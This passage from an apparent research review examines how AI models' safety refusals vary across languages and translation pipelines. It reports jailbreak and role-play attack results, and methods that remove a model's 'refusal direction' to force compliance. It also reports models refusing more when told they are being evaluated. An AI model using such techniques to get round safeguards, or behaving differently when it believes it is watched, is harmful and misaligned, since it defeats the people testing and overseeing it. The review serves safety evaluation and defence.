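The direction of the effect can also differ between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that, with a cue suggesting ordinary use, Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 71.9% of harmful prompts in English and an average of 83.1% in five Indian languages, while Qwen3 32B refused 80.9% and 68.4%, respectively. A study of only one of these models could conclude that translation makes models safer or more dangerous, depending on which one it tested.

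In the same experiment, explicitly telling models that they were being evaluated raised every model's refusal rate in every language. Rates rose most where they had been lowest, so for Qwen3 32B the gap between English and the five other languages shrank from 12.5 points to 3.1. Many models probably treat a bare list of dangerous requests as a test even without being told. If so, benchmarks such as MultiJail may understate the gap between languages in ordinary conversation.

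Researchers also test different kinds of harmful requests. Shukla and colleagues found that translation raised the unsafe-response rate more for their adversarial prompts than for their realistic ones, and concluded that safety training is tied to the form of English sentences. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found the opposite with WildJailbreak, a collection of long prompts that present a request as part of a story or role-play. In Bengali, refusals of these prompts rose by 27.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B, and the answers became less harmful in every language.

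Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, because a judge model rated 99.7% of the translated prompts as keeping the original intent. The researchers think the two models follow elaborate role-play less well outside English, which would make jailbreaks that rely on it less effective. When Llama did not refuse, its answers scored 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages. Plain requests don't depend on role-play, and in Lee and colleagues' Korean tests, too, removing the jailbreak wording reversed the gap for open models. The paper recommends reporting plain and adversarial requests separately, which would explain some of the conflict between published figures.

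Translation errors could bias the results in either direction. A garbled request can make a model look safe, but if an error only blurs the wording, the model may fail to detect the danger and still give useful help. MultiJail used human translators, XSafety and CompositeHarm used corrected machine translation, and Gaikwad used machine translation alone. Human checking reduces errors, but it also makes the text cleaner than what a person using a translation app would send.

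Automated judges can also add to the measured differences between languages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise in which several countries, including Kenya and South Korea, tested safeguards with over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Automated judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so researchers can't assume that a judge is reliable just because a language is well resourced. The exercise also found that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, particularly outside English.

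Even an accurate judge can mislead if it only decides whether an answer is harmful, because a model may give a harmless answer when it hasn't understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on translated requests. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. But the models could work out what a request was asking for 99.2% of the time in English and only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in those languages.

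In English, 70.1% of the harmless answers were refusals and 23.8% were failures, such as misunderstandings or unusable text. In the six other languages tested, 23.3% to 60.8% were refusals and 37.5% to 71.2% were failures. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, found that English answers were generally safe and well written, while answers in African languages were more often both unsafe and badly written. It warns that a test that ignores writing quality may overestimate safety, because a garbled answer can pass for a refusal.

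A model that gives harmless answers only because it doesn't understand the prompt is not reliably safe. Refusals should persist as the model improves, but this protection will weaken as it learns the language. The next version could give more harmful answers in Swahili because it understands Swahili better, even if its tendency to refuse hasn't changed.

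## Experiments that separate translation from language and culture

Suppose a model refuses a request in English but answers the Swahili version. The translator may have changed the request, or the model may be less cautious in Swahili. The request may also mention something American, such as a Social Security number, that means little in Kenya. Comparing refusal rates alone doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

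### A method from exam design

Exam designers have a similar problem. When pupils in one country do badly on a question, they may know less, or the question may be badly translated or about something unfamiliar. Designers use item response theory to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues applied it to refusals. In their version, each AI model is a pupil, each harmful request is a question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

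P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every request |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language than the other terms predict |
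| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

σ again converts the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Exam designers call τ differential item functioning. A maths question about cricket scores has it if pupils who have never seen cricket do worse on the question than pupils who have seen it and are equally good at maths.

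If a model's safety exceeds a request's difficulty by 1.3 before τ is subtracted, and α is 1, the chance of a safe response is σ(1.3), or 0.79. If something about the request in Swahili gives it a τ of 1, the difference falls to 0.3 and the chance to 0.57. In the study, α averaged 2.72, and at that value the same τ would lower the chance from 0.97 to 0.69.

If every request became equally harder in Swahili, the equation alone couldn't show whether the cause was γ or an identical τ for each request. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests whose results were most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other requests have a small τ. The resulting values depend on these choices. When the researchers used each of the other languages instead of English as the reference, the models' safety ranking stayed much the same, but lists of the 100 largest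 gaps from two different reference languages typically shared only about 55 entries.

When Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, including τ improved the equation's predictions. The full equation ranked a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. When they hid a whole language, τ brought no improvement. A developer who knows which requests get unsafe responses in Bengali therefore can't use this method to predict which ones will get them in Swahili.

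### Models that did worst in English

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most at several randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. They collected ten answers to each request from each configuration, or 1.9 million responses. Many of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the companies' strongest.

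Twenty-two configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so this is better evidence about a few models than about 22 separate systems. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English.

The Grok models had the largest reversal, with an unsafe-response rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding explains little of it. After the researchers removed answers that showed the model hadn't understood the language, the rate was still at least 6 points higher in English than in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

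Zhang and colleagues don't know why some models do worst in English. One possibility is that people wrote the requests in English, so the wording works best in that language. The researchers doubt this is the main cause, because it should have affected every company's models but didn't.

They repeated the analysis on 3,080 prompts from XSafety, with 53 configurations and one answer to each prompt. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had left the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The reversal isn't limited to MultiJail, but a developer can't treat it as a fixed property of a model.

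### How much translation explains

To test whether bad translations caused the prompt-specific gaps, Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automated quality scores. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ (the correlation squared). On XSafety, the correlation was −0.02.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. When nearly all the translations in a test are good, their quality can't explain much of the variation, even if the few bad ones have a large effect. A live service in Gikuyu, where machine translation is much weaker, could have a much higher share of poor translations. The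 automated scores also agreed only loosely with the native speakers' ratings, so any link measured with those scores would look weaker.

Six of the mistranslations were severe. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". In a question about selling drugs to children, "drugs" became "medicine", a confusion that "dawa" can also cause in Swahili. In Chinese, a question about how to "roofie" (drug) someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

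Errors like these can make a model look less safe, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about warming a car. Oddly, though, GPT-5.2, the judge, still labelled more than half the answers to that question as unsafe. Either the models guessed that the person meant theft, or the judge marked harmless answers as harmful. In both cases, the result is weak evidence about safety training in Bengali.

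Mistranslation also can't fully explain the gap for that request. The gap was almost as large in Thai (7.9) as in Bengali (8.2), but the Thai version isn't among the six severe errors.

This one request affects another of the study's findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft, and link this to earlier evidence that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, with an average τ of 4.02, but at least seven of those 18 are the car request in different languages. Without those seven, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination.

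Culture may explain some of the remaining gaps. Native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of the 12 asked in Bengali for an American senator's Social Security number, and another asked in Thai for the home address of a partner at a US investment firm. It is hard to know whether 12 out of 30 is unusually high without the same check on requests that had no gap.

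The two test sets don't cleanly separate human from machine translation. MultiJail was presented as human-translated, but the native speakers found problems in 11% of the translations they rated. XSafety started as Google Translate output, which professionals then corrected. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes both as machine translations. Because of the professional corrections, the XSafety result doesn't show what would happen with the uncorrected machine translation that people get from an app.

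### Changing language and setting separately

MultiJail keeps its American references in every language, so a Korean version tests the Korean language and a foreign setting together. Lee and colleagues designed *ROK-FORTRESS* to vary the two independently. It contains 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. For the 670 that mention particular places or institutions, they prepared four versions:

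| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | The original request | English, with Korean places and institutions |
| Korean | A translation of the original | Korean, with Korean places and institutions |

For example, Groom Lake, a secret US test site, became the Anheung Test Site in the Korean setting. The other 565 requests mention nothing local and have only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers did all the translation and adaptation, without AI tools.

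Each request has up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains a particular kind of harmful detail. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, with higher weights for more dangerous details. The harm score is the weight of the questions answered "yes" as a percentage of the total weight, and a refusal scores 0. For example, if the questions have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and only the last is answered "yes", the response scores 50, because 3 is half of the total weight of 6.

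Across 14 models, the average score was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower in a Korean setting than in an American one. Both effects appeared in all four risk areas, including terrorism and fraud, but varied greatly between models. Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points lower in Korean, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 showed no such drop. On MultiJail, Mistral Large 3 had been markedly less safe in low-resource languages, so the same model can look safer or less safe outside English depending on the language and the prompts.

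Switching to Korean lowered the score for two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, by 7 to 8 points less in the Korean setting than in the American one. For these models, then, the effect of language depended on the setting. A test that translated only the American originals would overestimate how much using Korean protects those models' users in Korea.

The averages also hide individual cases that changed in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues examined 1,048 cases in which changing only the language changed whether a model complied. The model complied in English and refused in Korean in 711 of them, and did the opposite in 336.

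Changing the setting of a request could also make a model more or less likely to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

### Why Korean lowered the harm score

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the attacks were specialised for English. The attackers had repeatedly refined them against models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, using role-play, emotional appeals and disguised wording. Translation may spoil such tricks even when it preserves the meaning.

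The second is that models treat Korean as a sign of risk and become more cautious. Refusals of harmless requests support this. Each harmful request in the benchmark has a harmless counterpart, such as a question about cleaning a toilet with bleach or ammonia. Closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, refused 7.0% of the harmless requests in English and 11.3% in Korean. Their refusals of harmful requests rose by almost the same amount, from 61.2% to 65.9%. They were more reluctant in general in Korean, with little sign that they recognised danger better. Both refusal rates rose less in open models, which anyone can download.

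Refusals don't account for the whole difference. When Lee and colleagues excluded them, the remaining answers were still about 10 points less harmful in Korean. Answer length probably doesn't explain the rest. The Korean answers had about half as many characters, but Korean needs fewer characters to say the same thing, and the Korean answers were longer when measured in tokens.

To test the first explanation, the researchers reduced every attack to a plain request of one or two sentences. For instance, a long prompt that disguised bomb-making instructions as a book became "How do I make a homemade explosive device?" They then counted how often each model complied.

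Models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests overall, and the effect of language now depended on the type of model. The five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Two of the four Korean models also complied less often in Korean, and the other two hardly changed. These figures are compliance rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10-point drop in harm score.

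The reversal for open models fits the first explanation, since Korean seemed to protect them only while the attacks relied on English wording. For closed models, the caution persisted without the tricks, which fits the second explanation. Paraphrasing each attack in English would help to confirm this by showing how much of the drop comes from rewording alone. People who refine attacks until they work will keep some that succeeded partly by luck, and those would tend to do worse after any rewording.

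The effect of a Korean setting is also less certain than the average suggests. In CAGE, another benchmark that Lee and colleagues cite, prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. CAGE covers broader kinds of harm and uses prompts that a language model wrote, so both results could be right, but together they rule out a general rule that local references make models safer.

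### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Even a carefully adapted prompt starts from an idea someone had in English. LinguaSafe, a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages, combines translated and culturally adapted items with text that people wrote in their own language, from sources such as online forums and social media. Earlier research cited in the LinguaSafe paper found that such native text was more toxic than translations from English and expressed harm more subtly.

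Native items make a test more realistic but harder to interpret. A Bengali insult from a forum may have no English counterpart, so researchers can't measure how often a model's response changes between the two languages. Ning and colleagues also used two safety classifiers to select harmful native texts. Some classifiers miss almost all harmful text in certain languages, so this filtering may have removed the examples that are hardest for models to recognise.

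LinguaSafe reports scores by language and by type of harm, but not separately for translated, transcreated and native items. It therefore shows how to build a more realistic test, but not whether native wording changes refusals.

Ning and colleagues' vulnerability scores add to the evidence that English isn't always safest. The scores, where lower is better, combine tests of whether a model recognises harmful text with tests of how it responds. Ning and colleagues write that most models did much better in English, but English had the best score for only four of the nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. It was also oversensitive to harmless prompts in Thai, much as closed models were in Korean.

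### The refusal direction

All these experiments infer causes from a model's answers. Another line of research examines its internal activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer of the network. Arditi and colleagues had found that refusals in English depend largely on a single direction in these numbers. To locate it, researchers subtract one average from another:

r = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

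They can then remove whatever part of the model's activations x lies along that direction, using r̂, which is r scaled to a length of 1:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In a model with only two numbers in each layer and a refusal direction of (1, 0), removing that direction would change activations of (3, 4) to (0, 4), eliminating the part associated with refusing. Adding the direction instead makes refusals more likely.

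Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether this refusal direction is the same in 14 languages. They used Google Translate to turn English requests into the other 13, including Arabic, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the direction found in English made models much more likely to comply in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in most languages.

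The models therefore seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in all these languages, but they don't use it equally often. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the activations for harmful and harmless requests were often less distinct outside English. If this explains the difference, the model can refuse in Yoruba but often fails to recognize that a request is harmful.

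The 82.9% needs some caution because Wang and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance. In Gaikwad's smaller test, the same model gave unsafe answers to at most 11% of the Yoruba requests. The prompts, translators and judges differed, but much of the gap could be confused or useless answers that were neither refusals nor dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others, and they cite research on the refusal direction as support for this pattern. The two findings are compatible but concern different things. The same pattern would appear across models if developers trained them carefully on every kind of harm, whether or not each model refuses through a single direction.

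### Where the shared mechanism weakens

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' test. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a single model, Qwen2.5 14B. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. Ivanova checked the machine translations relying on fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Persian, which is less reliable than a check by native speakers.

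The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests were also harder to tell apart in its activations in these three languages than in English. On a scale where 1 means two completely distinct groups and 0 means heavy overlap, English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Bashkir 0.05 and Tajik 0.07.

When a model already complies with 92% of requests, removing the refusal direction can't raise the figure much. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room each intervention used:

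Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 99%, so Δ was 0.74 ÷ 0.75, or 0.99. Removing the Belarusian direction also worked well in English. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, where compliance was 6%, and it lowered compliance in Bashkir itself.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't work reliably in any language. The Tajik results are more mixed, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 72% (Δ ≈ 0.63). Directions from languages with few refusals may be poor estimates because the method needs examples of refusal.

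Adding the English direction is more informative because it shows whether the mechanism still works when activated. Compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, from 92% to 43% in Tajik, and to 1% in Belarusian. The English mechanism can therefore produce many refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model still complies with many requests in those languages.

This helps explain why more safety training in English may not be enough. Training can strengthen the refusal mechanism, but the model still has to recognise that a request in Tajik is harmful before the mechanism is triggered. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that common safety training methods often brought larger improvements in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

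### Predictions for translating into English first

Each experiment suggests how a model would behave if a service translated requests into English before the model read them. If the translation is as clear as the English test prompts, the model should behave as it did in English. Translation keeps the local details of a request, so the best comparison for someone in Korea is the English version with Korean places and institutions. The table shows what should change if the translation is that clear.

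| Model and behaviour | Reads the person's language | Reads English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B complies with harmful Tajik requests | 92.0% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B complies with harmful Yoruba requests | 82.9% | 1.9% |
| Grok models give unsafe answers to Bengali requests | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Closed models refuse harmful Korean requests | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Closed models refuse harmless Korean requests | 14.7% | 10.9% |

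For small models in low-resource languages, translating first should restore most of the missing refusals. But for the Grok models in Bengali, it should nearly double the rate of unsafe answers. In Korean, it should make closed models more helpful with harmless requests but less cautious with harmful ones, so whether it is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs helpfulness against caution.

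The item-response equation shows where these predictions could fail. When the model reads English, γ and δ drop out, along with any τ that came from the person's language, but the translator can introduce a new difficulty. If it translated a Bengali request to hot-wire a car as an English request to warm one up, the model would again have no reason to refuse.

Translation could affect deliberate attacks differently from plain requests. If English tricks work less well in Korean because translation disturbs their wording, then a trick that someone perfects in Korean should also work somewhat less well once it is translated into English. That protection wouldn't last against someone who can test the translated service repeatedly, because they would be refining the attack against the translator and the model together.

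## Experiments with a translator before or after the model

A researcher could test those predictions directly by giving a chatbot the same requests in the person's language and through a translator, then comparing the refusals. The closest experiments each cover only part of a translated service. Some put a translator in front of a safety filter instead of a chatbot, others examine the translator's own output, and one studies AI agents that read foreign web pages. There is therefore little direct evidence about refusals in a complete translated service, and several of the conclusions below are inferences.

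Tests on translated prompts show how much a translator could improve refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe questions in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B wrongly refused 6.4% of the safe questions in English and 20.6% in Turkish. A perfect translator would give Turkish speakers the English results from both models.

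A real translator would spoil some requests. If it hid the danger in a share e of the unsafe questions, and Llama answered all of those, the refusal rate would be:

refusals through the translator = 97.5% × (1 − e)

Llama refuses 69.5% of unsafe questions when used directly. Translating the questions first would raise that rate unless the translator hid the danger in more than about 29% of them.

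### Translating for a safety filter

Safety filters, the small classifiers that check messages for harm, often do worse outside English. *MrGuard* (2025) describes one that caught an unsafe request in English but missed it in Chinese. A service can translate text into English before filtering it, or use a filter trained in several languages.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared these approaches on toxic and hateful text that people had written in 17 languages. It used four translators, including NLLB and GPT-4o, and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In 13 of 16 languages, the best pairing of a translator and an English filter beat the best off-the-shelf filter that read the original. Where a filter had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translating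 first did better in only three of seven.

The researchers chose the best pairing for each language from the test results themselves, and testing four translators gave translation more chances to do better. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used a single multilingual filter throughout.

The benefit was larger in languages with more text and better machine translation, so it was smallest where people most need it. But when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the judging, translating first helped in six of the seven low-resource languages. This setup is closer to a chatbot's situation, since a chatbot also has to understand a request before it can refuse.

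*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) pairs a translator with a filter. The translator covers 132 languages and puts text into English, which the filter then labels safe or unsafe. Accuracy was 97.2% on English text. To test the other languages, the researchers used Google's translator to turn 500 texts into each of them, and X-Guard translated them back before labeling them. Accuracy fell to 70.4%. Since the filter stayed the same, most of the loss probably comes from the two translations. The researchers traced low scores in several languages to failures of their own translator.

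They also compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger filter that reads the original text. X-Guard was more accurate in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, while Llama Guard was more accurate in French, Italian and Spanish. X-Guard's accuracy averages about 78% and Llama Guard's about 79%. X-Guard did worst in French and Spanish, which good translators handle well, so a better translator might have changed the result.

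Training one filter in many languages avoids the translation step. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a filter on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. On one test set, its F1 score was 0.88 in English and 0.83 in translation. MD Judge, a filter trained mostly on English, fell from 0.83 to 0.43 on the same texts. If the English scores are the upper limit, translating into English first could recover at most about 0.05 for PolyGuard and 0.40 for MD Judge. A service that already has a good multilingual filter therefore has little reason to translate texts before filtering them.

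PolyGuard's 17 languages don't include Swahili. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers Swahili and six other low-resource African languages, using training data that a language model translated from English. The translator's mistakes therefore end up in the training data rather than in live messages, where a single mistake can let a dangerous request through. One bad training example among thousands probably does little damage.

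### How input translation changes a request

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* measured how often translation changes whether a request looks harmful. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled English prompts and their translations into 11 languages without seeing the two versions together. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless in translation. For Turkish the figure was 7.1%, well below the 29% at which translating first would lose its advantage for Llama.

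Some of these changes are the judge's mistakes, because Gemma agreed with the datasets' labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. When given both versions side by side, it labeled only 0.3% of the safety prompts and conversations as softened by the translator, though the researchers warn that model judges tend to be lenient.

Human annotators also found few changes. Kumar and colleagues asked three annotators to label 50 texts per language as harmful or safe, both in English and in translation. The majority labels for the two versions agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (like kappa, this is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). But the same people labelled both versions, which makes a match more likely, and they agreed with one another much less, with an alpha of 0.46.

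All these checks used clean written prompts translated from English, so they didn't test what people type or say in their own language. Two invented Swahili examples show what can go wrong. Suppose the bean farmer wants help with a message to her neighbour that ends "Utakiona cha mtema kuni." The phrase literally refers to what a woodcutter goes through, but as a threat it means roughly "You'll regret this." A literal English translation would mention firewood and contain no obvious threat, so the model might polish the message for her.

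A harmless request can also become alarming. "Nataka kumpiga mtoto wangu picha" means "I want to take a picture of my child", but the verb "kupiga" on its own means "to hit". If the speech software missed the last word, the translator would correctly render the rest as "I want to hit my child." The model would then refuse or urge her to seek help, and she would not know why.

Translation into English can also hide how formally people are addressing each other. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, notes that conversational English has very few markers of formality. A model that reads only the English may miss that a message is insultingly familiar towards an elder.

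Translators can also lose whole messages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* includes 370 conversations in each language. After several rounds of repair, three Bengali translations and one Polish translation were still missing messages, which made them unusable. If the farmer explains in one message that the seed belongs to her neighbour and asks for the letter in a later one, losing the first message would remove the model's reason to refuse.

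Another 274 translations, 1.2% of those checked, had passed the format checks although the text was still in English. The same error in a live service would leave some Swahili in the text the model reads. This may not matter much for a strong model. Zhou and colleagues mixed languages within requests in nine ways, and GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests, depending on the method. Mixing languages affected a Mistral model more.

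### Translators that refuse or answer

A language model used as a translator keeps its safety training, which is why ChatGPT refused to translate parts of SafetyBench. *Translate, then Detect* found that Llama 3.1 8B also refused to translate some toxic texts. Further training on translation examples lowered its refusal rate in every language, and in a sample that people checked, the retrained model translated every text. The program used to detect the original refusals overcounted them in some languages. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the flagged refusals in the sample were real.

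After retraining, the translator never refused, but it could still translate badly. The English filter became more accurate in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of text, and less accurate in some low-resource ones.

Clear instructions don't completely solve the problem either. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used GPT-5-mini with instructions to translate without answering the prompt or making it safer. Of 6,820 translations of conversations and jailbreak prompts, 978 (14%) still needed repair. These failures include broken formatting and missing messages as well as refusals, so 14% is not a refusal rate. A first attempt by GPT-4o fixed 392, and later attempts fixed all but four of the rest, but a live service has only seconds to fix a translation, which is too short for several attempts.

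The choice of model also matters. In a trial with 70 Thai items and the same instructions, GPT-5.1 returned properly formed translations of all 70. GPT-4o returned 65, and its failures included refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned 59, but 66 when the instructions stressed natural wording.

If the translator replied "I can't translate this", the model would receive that sentence as the farmer's message and might ask what she wanted translated. That would be harmless if she had wanted a forged letter, but serious if she were describing an assault and asking where to get help, because the model would never receive her account. A translator that answered messages instead of translating them could write the forged letter itself, and the request would never reach the chatbot's safeguards.

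A dedicated translator such as NLLB has no chat training, so it doesn't refuse a text or answer it instead of translating. It may still translate harmful text poorly. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that their translator had been trained on too little harmful text, and they retrained it on a million examples. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages the translator already covered. The new examples resembled the test texts, which could explain much of the gain.

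The language models in *Translate, then Detect* were also less affected than NLLB by how much text was available in a language. Their advantage may disappear when small errors average out. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB as translators of safety training data. With each translator, the resulting model gave unsafe answers to about 1.7% of MultiJail prompts. This result is weak evidence about a live service, where a single bad translation can decide the answer.

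*New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a reasoning model asked to translate Irish into Chinese may first translate it into English without being told to. The extra step can change the meaning. This risk applies mainly to services built on a model that works in a language other than English, because a service that translates between Swahili and English already has English at one end.

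A service that handles sensitive subjects could sensibly use a language model with extra translation training and fall back on a dedicated translator whenever the model's output looks like a refusal.

### Agents that read foreign pages

Some assistants open web pages to answer a request, which adds text in more languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested ten models on 296 harmful tasks in seven languages. Each request included the address of a page that would directly help with the task. The model decided whether to fetch the page, and if it did, it received a saved copy and wrote an answer. GPT-4o then judged whether the answer was harmful.

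| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Request in six other languages instead of English | Models fetched the page for 67.4% of harmful requests, up from 46.9% |
| Page in another language, request still in English | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Answer required in the page's language instead of English, request still in English | Harmful answers from four closed models rose from 50.3% to 57.4% |
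| Instructions and tool descriptions in another language instead of English | The same four models fetched pages for 5.8 to 12.1 points more of the harmful requests |

The closed models fetched the page more often in Igbo than in English only when the request was harmful. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank from 56.5 points to 22.0. When the models had to find an address themselves, they also opened pages for harmful requests more often in other languages (23.9% to 57.9%) than in English (14.9%).

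Poor translation explains only a little of the rise in fetching. Two judge models checked whether each translation kept the requested action, its target and any conditions. Depending on the language and the judge, they accepted between 86.5% and 100% of the requests and at least 97.3% of the pages. For the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, fetching rose by 23.3 points, compared with 27.5 for all Igbo requests. No native speakers checked the translated requests, so the judges may have missed wording that sounded odd or unusually innocent.

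A service that translated requests into English would probably avoid most of the extra fetching, as long as the danger was still visible in the translation. The last row of the table suggests it should also leave the developer's instructions in English.

The third row is the most useful for comparing kinds of translated use, because the request was always in English. Requiring an English answer resembles a service that translates the answer afterwards, while requiring an answer in the page's language resembles one that translates only the request and lets the model write the reply. In Chinese and Hindi, requiring the page's language produced 12.3 points more harmful answers than requiring English (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5). In Igbo and Swahili, the difference was only 1.4 points, and the interval included zero (−2.2 to 5.1). Across the four languages, 52% of the answers that became harmful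 had been refusals when the model had to use English.

When four small models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of their harmless answers were refusals. Another 79.2% were unusable or cited the language as the problem. Having such a model answer in English and translating the answer afterwards would at least let it refuse clearly.

Many agents also have a filter that checks each action before they carry it out. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that translating the user's request barely affected leading models used as filters but changed more of the verdicts of small and purpose-built filters.

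### Refusals and warnings after output translation

An English refusal helps only if it is still a refusal after translation. *AfriGuard* comes closest to testing this. It used Grok 3 to write refusals in English, translated them into African languages with Google Translate, and asked reviewers whether the translations still worked as refusals. It instructed Grok to refuse clearly and give a reason, which makes this a favourable case, because more can be lost in translating a hesitant or partial refusal.

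The tool-use study offers a rough measure from the opposite direction. GPT-4o judged answers in low-resource languages as written and again after NLLB had translated them into English. Its labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of the answers, so the verdict changed for about 5% to 28%. Some of these changes will come from GPT-4o misreading the original, as in other studies that judge translated answers.

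The remaining risks are inferred from reasoning rather than experiments. Suppose the model answers the farmer's request with "I can't write the letter in her name, but I can help you write one in your name." In Swahili, "in her name" is "kwa jina lake" and "in your name" is "kwa jina lako". If the translator used "lake" in both places, the answer would contain a refusal to forge the letter followed by an offer to help forge it. Even with a correct translation, a farmer listening to a synthetic voice on a cheap phone could mishear "lako" as "lake" and take the partial refusal as consent.

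A weakened warning is harder to catch than a lost negation such as the missing "si" in the seed warning. "Usinyunyizie dawa" means "Do not spray", while "Ni vyema usinyunyizie dawa" means "It is better not to spray." Both contain the negative, so a program that looked for missing negatives would pass the weaker version. It would also pass a translation that dropped "probably".

Helpline numbers, by contrast, fail when the translator leaves them unchanged. Developers sensibly tell translators to do this, but it means the American 988 is passed on wherever the person is.

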